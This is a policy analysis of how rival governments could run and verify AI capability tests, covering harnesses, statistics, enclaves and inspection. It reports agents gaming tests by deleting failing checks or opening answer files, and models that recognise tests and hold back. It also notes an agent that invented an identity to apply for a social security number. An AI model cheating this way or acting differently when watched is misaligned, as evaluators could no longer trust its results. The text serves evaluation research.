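| Attempts | 40 on each network, all of them reported |
| Language | English and Chinese, with instructions that native speakers have checked |
| Scoring | Share of runs that finish, and average number of steps completed |
| Cheating | Leaving the simulated network or opening answer files; reported separately and counted as failure |

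Testers must choose the threat first because their other choices depend on it. "Skill at cyberattack" could mean finding an unknown flaw in a browser or moving through a badly defended office network, and a model may be good at only one of these. The tasks must then represent the chosen threat and be set at a difficulty where some models pass and others fail.

A model's name isn't enough to identify what the testers used. Developers make new versions under the same name, and a company that hosts a model may compress its parameters to save computing power, which can make the model less capable. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, recommends recording the host and investigating any large difference from published scores. Testers should also record whether safeguards were on, so that readers don't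 mistake a refusal for inability.

The guidance says testers should always score every model's answers in the same way. But if they want to find the most each model can do, identical prompts may be unfair, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Two governments could then use the same resources, such as tokens and staff time, on each model and let the prompts differ.

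Testers should tune their prompts on practice tasks only. Otherwise they will tend to choose the prompt that happened to work best on the final tasks, and so overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for first trials, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

The number of attempts matters partly because testers can measure success as the average across attempts or as at least one success. A model that solves a task in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The average measures the model's reliability, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

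NAAIMES also recommends that testers decide which experiments to run and draft the report before they start testing the model, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result later. Its guidance covers only automatically graded tests that use existing tasks. It leaves out safeguard tests and uplift studies, and refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems of testing agents. The United States and China would therefore have to work out many of the rules for the most sensitive tests themselves.

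### One model in two harnesses

A test harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test and limits its attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In the first harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

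News reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had taken the test in the first harness. The Next Web admits that it made this mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness affected Sol's score.

A common harness lets testers compare models under the same conditions, but it can lower the score of a model designed for different software. A Chinese laboratory could fairly object if American testers used only a harness that suited American models. Testing each model in its developer's own harness as well would show how much the harness affects the score. For a dangerous capability, the higher of the two scores matters more, since an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

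Changes to a harness don't always have such large effects. In a 2025 exercise on cyberattack tasks, described below, testers found no significant change when they altered the agents' instructions or removed one of their tools. The models also gained very little from using more than a million tokens. But in 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens. A token limit that was generous for one generation of models can hide much of what the next can do, so testers who want to track progress over time must either keep the old limit or retest older models with a new one.

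UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter tasks, so that it can compare models from different years, but allows up to 100 million on simulated networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lower limit understates what recent models can do.

### The network's joint exercises

The international network began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member, and no Chinese institute is listed as a participant in the published exercises. According to the UK government, the network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain is its coordinator.

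| Exercise | Participants | Main models | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual part |
| June 2025 | Every member except the United States; Singapore led | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harmful request | 10 |
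| July 2025 | Every member except the United States; Singapore and Britain led | Four unnamed models | Agents that might commit fraud, leak data or attack computers | 9 for fraud and leaks |

In the first exercise, the teams' mathematics scores differed because of technical details they could correct, but their reading scores differed because they had chosen to prompt the model differently. The American team told the model to reason before answering, spent extra time on its instructions, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore gave it simple instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. Britain gave it simple instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. None of these results was wrong, but they show how much one model's score can depend on the testers' effort, so two governments would learn more from a range of results than from a single number.

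In the second exercise, on language and scoring, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people checked the verdicts of another AI model that acted as judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 10.6% in Mandarin and 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the tested model then gave harmful help.

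People could also disagree about what counted as harm. Canadian testers found that one copyright prompt didn't work as a test, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. American and Chinese law differ far more on what people may say or publish. The two countries would find it easier to agree on scoring rules for breaking into a network, because both prohibit private citizens from doing it.

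The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the third exercise tested agents and that its results came out when the network met in Vancouver. For fraud and data leaks, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each language. One model acted safely in about 46% of cases and the other in 23%.

Agents' behaviour proved harder to judge than models' answers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI judge disagreed with human testers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second in 23–41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the testers, but stricter in Mandarin. If American and Chinese testers relied on such a judge, the same behaviour could pass in English and fail in Chinese. Speakers of each language would have to check a sample of the verdicts before either side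 could trust the comparison.

Translation also caused failures unrelated to safety. Agents use tools written in code, and if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could stop working. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points when it had three attempts at each task, and most of the loss occurred in tool use. Experts had checked only part of the machine translation, so the translation may account for some of this gap.

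The division of work would also matter to a Chinese tester. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and checked results, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) found no record that it ran a model. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't by itself give an institute authority over how the evaluation works. Rivals could avoid this problem if each wrote half the tasks and both ran all of them.

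By November 2026 the network had published no further joint exercise. Two members, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, continued on their own and tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when no one is attacking them (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The United States also remains active. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, and CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network. Beijing may dislike that, but Chinese testers can use the network's methods without joining. They could repeat the first exercise with CAISI, using public problems and one open-weight model from each country. Both sides would learn whether their methods agree, without the scores revealing anything new.

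### Three successes and six

Testing models only a few times can also make them look more different than they are. In April 2026 UK AISI tested a version of Mythos on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated company network. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished in 6 of 10, but both results are based on very few attempts.

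A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method suits small samples. If p is the share of successes, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier version: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Later version: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |

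The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same true rate. If the nine successes and eleven failures were dealt at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time.

The later version may still be better. A tester who began by treating every success rate as equally likely for each version would conclude from these results that the later one is better with about 90% probability. UK AISI also found that the later version finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An official could reasonably use this evidence to prepare for a stronger model, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a rival of hiding progress.

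To plan a better test, suppose the true rates are p₁ = 30% and p₂ = 60%, with an average of p̄ = 45%. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of attempts each version needs is then about

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 42.

That makes 84 runs. A run with Claude Opus cost UK AISI about $85, so at that price the total would be about $7,100, which either government could easily afford. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the earlier version of Mythos, but this doesn't prove that the two models are equally capable.

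Repeated attempts at one simulated network only show how well a model attacks that network. In the third joint exercise, the choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting the testers varied, and going from five attempts per task to ten reduced the uncertainty very little. Those benchmarks had 40 and 79 tasks, so even one attempt per task gave dozens of results. Two governments with a limited budget may learn more from adding simulated networks than from a fortieth attempt at the first one.

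The average number of steps completed also measures partial progress, which a count of finished runs leaves out. A model that always stops at step 31 is much more dangerous than one that always stops at step 2, although neither finishes.

### When a model cheats

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. It may search for the answers online, delete a check that its program keeps failing or find a solution file that the testers left behind. CAISI points out that agents have more opportunities to do this than chatbots, because they can run code and may have access to the internet.

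The rule for counting such attempts can change the result completely. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It defines length by how long a skilled person would take. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated, according to R&D World. METR (2026) published three estimates:

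| Rule for cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

If an American tester used the first rule and a Chinese tester the last, their figures for the same model could differ by a factor of more than 20. A shared rule would remove that difference, but the resulting figure could still be wrong, and METR considers none of its three estimates robust.

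The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Looking up the answer is plainly cheating in a mathematics test, but cheating may be harder to define in a cyberattack test, since real intruders look for passwords that someone has left exposed. One possible rule is to count a shortcut as success if a real network might contain it, and as cheating if it exists only because of the test.

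Testers then have to find the cheating. CAISI has too many records to read by hand, so it uses AI reviewers. It gives them a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and a category for anything else. NAAIMES recommends checking such reviewers against people's judgement on a sample. American and Chinese testers could exchange the list and the number of cases of each kind without sharing the full records, which might reveal how to carry out an attack.

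### When a model recognises a test

Test tasks often look artificial. They may have tools that don't behave like real software, or a secret lying in an obvious place.

A model that detects such signs could behave more carefully than usual, making its safeguards look stronger than they are, or hold back, making it look less capable. It could also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the third joint exercise, an agent asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number did so, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least two English cases of such awareness in one model and five in the other, and attributed most of them to the design of the tools.

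Testers can make tasks more realistic and report how often a model says it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and NAAIMES notes that measuring this remains an unsolved research problem. As a partial check, testers can run two versions of the same task, one with the signs that it is a test removed. A large difference between the scores would suggest that those signs affect the model. If the scores are the same, the model may have recognised both versions or neither.

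A developer can also distort results, even without training on the test tasks. It may train the model on similar tasks, which raises the score more than the ability being tested. New tasks are the best protection, so the example protocol includes one network that no developer has seen. Each government could write its own tasks and keep them secret until the test, although a task is no longer secret once the other side has used it.

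These problems affect some conclusions more than others. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it can take over networks like that one, whatever it believed about the exercise. UK AISI concluded from Mythos's first three successes that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. UK AISI couldn't conclude the same about well-defended networks, because nobody was guarding the simulated one and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

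Failing a task is weaker evidence about a model's ability than completing it, because a model that doesn't finish may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, run out of tokens or been run in an unsuitable harness. In a safeguard test, a model that gives harmful help proves that its protections can fail, but even a hundred refusals don't prove that they will hold outside the test.

A rival can accept an alarming result more easily than a reassuring one. If Chinese testers reported that a Chinese model had taken over a network in 20 of 40 attempts under an agreed protocol, American officials would have little reason to think the testers had exaggerated the danger. If they reported none in 40, the true rate could still be up to about 9%, based on the Wilson interval, and the Americans would want to know how hard the testers had tried, whether the model had recognised the test and whether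 the runs had taken place at all.

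## Proving test results without revealing secrets

The simplest way to prove that a test took place is to hand over the model, the questions and the full record so that the other side can repeat the test, but rivals are unlikely to do that. A developer hides its model because a rival could copy it, and a tester hides its questions because a developer could train on them. If the developer runs the test, the tester may doubt that it used the right model or reported every answer. If the tester runs it, the developer has to trust the scores and the tester's promise to keep nothing.

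Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that testers' practice lags behind what is technically possible.

### What a test could leak

| Secret | Whose it is | How a test could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Developer | Testers copy them from the machine that runs the test |
| Model design and training methods | Developer | Testers read the developer's code |
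| The model's skills | Developer | Testers train another model on its answers |
| Test questions | Tester | The developer records them as they arrive |
| Hazardous answers | Both governments | Records of a biological or cyber test reach an attacker |
| Unpatched software flaws | The software's maker | The model finds a flaw, and a government keeps it for its spies |
| Data-centre hardware and security | Whoever hosts the test | Visiting inspectors see them |

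The two governments are already arguing about distillation, the copying of a model's skills through its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios, similarly accused mostly China-based groups, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

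After three US agencies repeated the charge in September, China's commerce ministry called it groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is common practice, that some American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that China would retaliate against any attempt to suppress its companies on this pretext.

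Both sides accept distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate when a developer makes a cheaper version of its own model, but objects to companies using it on someone else's model without permission. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The newspaper also reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller one.

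A dangerous-capability test brings out selected skills of this kind. The example protocol in the previous section allows 40 attempts on each of three simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or up to 12 billion tokens in all. Much of that would be text the model reads repeatedly, but a rival could learn from the rest, step by step, how a strong model attacks a network. A developer would be safer if only the score left the test machine, but the tester would then need a reason to believe the score.

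### Fixing the questions in advance

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file now and lets its owner reveal them later. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from the hash to the file.

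Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to test an American model on 200 questions:

1. The laboratory puts the questions, correct answers and scoring rules into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of the file before the test.
3. It runs the test, and both sides keep a record of the answers.
4. It gives the file to the developer, which calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

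If the hashes match, the laboratory can't have replaced easy questions with hard ones, or changed what counted as a correct answer, after seeing how the model did. Without the random number, a developer that suspected the laboratory of using a particular set of public questions could check by hashing that set and looking for a match.

The laboratory could still cheat by publishing hashes of several files and later revealing the one that gave the result it wanted. The two sides would have to agree on one hash for each test and void the test if the laboratory refused to reveal the file. Revealing the file also means its questions can't be reused in later tests, and a file about biological weapons may be too dangerous to reveal. The laboratory could instead hash each question separately and combine the hashes into one. It could then reveal a few questions chosen at random, prove that they belonged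 to the original set, and keep the others secret.

A developer can commit to its model in the same way. If the developer of an open-weight model gave testers a hash of its parameters before release, anyone could later confirm that the published model was the one the testers had examined. For a closed model, someone would have to calculate the hash on the machine that runs it.

A commitment also hides the questions only until the test begins, because the developer can read whatever a tester sends through its ordinary API. Contracts and promises not to keep records make the questions less likely to end up in training data, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) points out that the tester still has to trust the developer to honor those agreements.

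### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company that owns the computer can't read it. The processor can also report which software is running inside the enclave, which is called remote attestation.

Attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip and the chip uses to sign data. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes. A remote user sends a new random number, which must appear in the signed report so that the host can't reuse an old report. The user then compares the hashes with those of software they have already inspected.

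Trask and colleagues use this to protect two parties from each other:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software for the test.
2. One of them starts an enclave, and both check its attestation.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the tester its encrypted questions.
4. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result they agreed to share.

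Each side may also want to hide part of its own code. The scheme allows this as long as the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that produces a signed statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. The enclave publishes it in a public log. Customers could later receive a similar statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the tested model, but the developer would then have to serve them from enclaves too. So far the design exists only as a prototype.

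| Pilot | Model | Questions | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2, an old and small model | Five biology items | Did not protect valuable secrets on both sides |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 from each of three public benchmarks | Slow, and neither the model nor the questions were secret |
| Google, AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other harms | Google was both developer and host |
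| Google and Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private questions on content harmful in Singapore | Same |

The enclave used by Schnabl and colleagues was slow and expensive because it had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so even a genuine attestation would have understated what the original model could do.

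Newer chips have removed most of that extra computing. The pilot with AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used an Nvidia GPU that can work as an enclave. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia engineers, put the extra computing at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

The Gemini pilots are the best evidence so far that a developer can keep a commercial model secret while a tester keeps its questions secret. But both sides agreed to conditions that a rival would find much harder to accept. Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI agreed to proceed without having all of Google's code inspected, because some of it was too hard to replace with open-source parts. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google.

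AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and scored them. A developer worried about distillation would want the scoring done inside the enclave. That would mean relying on an automatic judge, and such judges often disagreed with people in the joint exercises described earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one GPU, but the largest models need many. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs in one machine. Trask and colleagues leave tests across many machines for future work.

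### Who can trust the chip?

An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud company only if the company can't extract the secret keys from the chip. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys that protect Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker could use such keys to bypass Nvidia's protection too, and run a model outside the enclave while appearing to run it inside.

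The attack requires physical access to the computer. An ordinary cloud customer may consider that unlikely, but a government has physical access to any data centre it controls. American and Chinese testers would each have to consider this attack if the other country hosted the test. The Gemini pilot with AVERI used both Intel's and Nvidia's technology.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also American companies. Chinese officials might suspect that Washington could obtain a manufacturer's keys or force it to add a backdoor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model and the test questions.

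### A room that both sides guard

A neutral testing room relies on guards and inspection instead. Both countries would examine the computers, disconnect them from outside networks and guard the room together. The developer would load its model, and the tester would load its questions. Only an agreed score sheet would leave the room, and both sides would then watch someone destroy the storage drives. Guards could also stop anyone from attaching a device like the one from Purdue and Georgia Tech.

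In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure, but they list building them as future work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The political drawback is that the developer would have to let its parameters leave its own building.

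Testing on neutral ground also doesn't guarantee that the chips can be trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable state hiding a flaw in a chip's design or manufacture. The paper therefore avoids relying on any processor that both sides must trust.

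One proposed device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the developer has to send the matching data to a separate facility, which reruns the calculations without revealing their contents to the inspector. Simple optical parts copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment is sending.

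The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. A developer could still get information past the device by hiding it in small variations in the model's answers. They calculate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the reruns more exact would reduce the leak.

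### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first commits to its model's parameters. It then runs the model on a question and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those parameters. The tester can check the proof without seeing the parameters or trusting the developer's chips. The developer still has to see the question to run the model, so this method does not keep the test secret.

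It also takes a huge amount of computing. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

Newer proof methods are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times for a 512-token text of 41 to 59 seconds with models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and about 131 seconds at 13 billion. Proof time grew much more slowly than model size. At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network would still take about 295 days to prove. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but the leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and long texts need more computation per token.

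*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some secrecy for speed. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, then reveals those along one path through the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But each check reveals the parameters on that path, and a developer might not want to keep giving pieces of its model to a rival.

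For now, zero-knowledge proofs are more realistic for a few short answers than for a whole test of an agent.

### Rerunning 45 results

An inspector can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 test results and commits to the full list. The inspector then picks 45 at random and reruns those tests, in an enclave or a guarded room, on the model whose hash the developer has published.

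If 5% of the results are false, each one chosen has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 45 are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 10%, so the inspector has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. In general, if p is the share of false results and k the number of reruns, the chance of finding one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their design. In that design, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports one record in a thousand.

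| Share of results that are false | Chance that 45 reruns find one | Reruns needed for a 90% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 36% | 230 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

The total number of results hardly matters. With only 200 results, ten of them false, the chance rises slightly, to about 93%.

Large lies are therefore easy to catch. A developer would have to falsify 40% of the results to report a 10% success rate for a model that succeeded 50% of the time, and five reruns would probably expose the lie. A developer that falsified 1% of the results could easily escape notice, but could change the score by at most one percentage point.

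Neither side should be able to choose the sample alone. They can choose it together by each committing to a secret random number, revealing both, and combining them to select which results to check. The developer must commit to its results before this process begins, or it could correct false ones that the inspector was about to check.

The calculation assumes that a rerun always shows whether a result is true. But a model may give a different answer to the same question because its output is partly random, or because small rounding differences add up. If an honest result failed to reproduce 1% of the time, an inspector who reran 45 honest results would have a 36% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. The two governments would need to agree beforehand how many mismatches would justify an accusation.

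Testers can avoid much of this by recording the random settings and using the same hardware and software for the rerun. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems then give identical output, and that DeepSeek has published software designed to do this for its V4 model. For an agent, the inspector could feed the recorded steps back to the model and check each response, because a fresh run might take a different route after one changed word.

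Rerunning the tests also can't reveal results that the developer left out. If the developer made 80 attempts and reported only the 40 weakest, all 40 would still be genuine. The protocol would have to fix the number of attempts and their random settings in advance, so that a missing attempt would be visible.

### Lessons from warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, they could measure its radiation, but the full measurement might reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light.

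The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. Inspectors have not yet used such a device under an arms control treaty to confirm that a country has dismantled its warheads, so the precedent is mainly technical.

An enclave that releases only a score works in much the same way and raises the same two worries. The owner of the secret fears the device will record too much, and the inspector fears the owner has rigged its output. Nuclear engineers have tried to satisfy both sides by designing the equipment together and building identical copies, so that the inspector can choose at random which copy to use and which to take apart.

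A radiation detector is easier to check than a modern GPU, because engineers can keep the detector's electronics simple enough to examine completely, while a GPU has billions of components. Inspectors can also put a seal and a number on a warhead, but a developer can copy a model without leaving a mark on the original. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which isn't a problem when inspecting warheads.

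Working together on the equipment may still be worthwhile. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping progress on arms control agreements. American and Chinese engineers could start with something much less sensitive, such as an enclave test of an open-weight model whose correct score both sides already know. Each side could try to fake a result or steal the other's questions, and then explain the methods it used.

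### The model that nobody declared

Even if all of this worked, and China proved that a particular model had failed to take over a simulated network in 40 honest attempts, American officials wouldn't know whether a Chinese laboratory had a stronger model that it hadn't mentioned. Chinese officials would have the same doubt about American laboratories.

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. In the search, inspectors must account for what known data centres are doing and look for hidden ones. Sensors could help at known centres by measuring their electricity use. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the electricity, inspectors would ask what the rest was for. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that could also help at known centres, but hidden ones are outside its scope.

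Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think governments could use these last three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. States will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

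Physical inspection of known data centres is already possible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA combines inspections with accounts of declared nuclear material, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work. A model leaves no radioactive traces, so inspectors would have to look for the chips and electricity its developer used.

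That works only for large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to track chips, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer ones. Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes far less computing than either approach is meant to detect. The two sides could partly account for such altered copies by testing declared models with their safeguards off.

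Governments could also begin with a narrower claim, that testers have examined every frontier model on public sale or available for download. A rival can see which models have been released, so it would notice if one had no test result. The claim would not cover secret military models or those that companies use only internally, and some of the most capable models are used internally for months before anyone outside hears of them.

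## Exchanging safety practice

Even a well-proven test result doesn't show what a developer will do about it. A company that learns its model can take over a simulated network may delay the launch, add safeguards or go ahead anyway. The "best practices" for testing that Bessent hopes to exchange could therefore include what counts as an alarming result, who acts on it and what a company changes after an accident. The table divides this into six practices. "Weights" means a model's parameters.

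| Practice | What each side would explain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Which result would change a developer's plans | Each company sets its own | Five official risk grades, as guidance; yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework |
| Test plans | Who runs which tests, and when | Companies choose; CAISI tests by agreement | Required tests mostly concern content; frontier tests are voluntary |
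| Release decisions | Who can stop a launch | The company | The company, and regulators for public services |
| Security of weights | How hard the model would be to steal | Company policies | Company promises; irrelevant once weights are public |
| Monitoring after release | How a developer would notice misuse | A promise in the White House accord | Official guidance on tracking agents |
| Incident review | What a developer changed after an accident | Company reports | Case studies in official guidance |

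### American promises

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on how companies should control their own models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length:

1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
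2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't assign a federal agency to supervise it. The accord doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, and Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it has no single testing method. One company's auditor could repeat the company's most important tests while another's only read the paperwork, and both companies would have kept their promise. Chinese officials would learn more from the instructions a company gives its auditor than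 from the accord.

Company frameworks are more detailed. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" level, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". A developer's framework reproduced by METR (2025) covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and includes a method for deciding when a risk is unacceptable.

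California's 2025 frontier AI law makes some of this compulsory. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. It doesn't require an independent audit.

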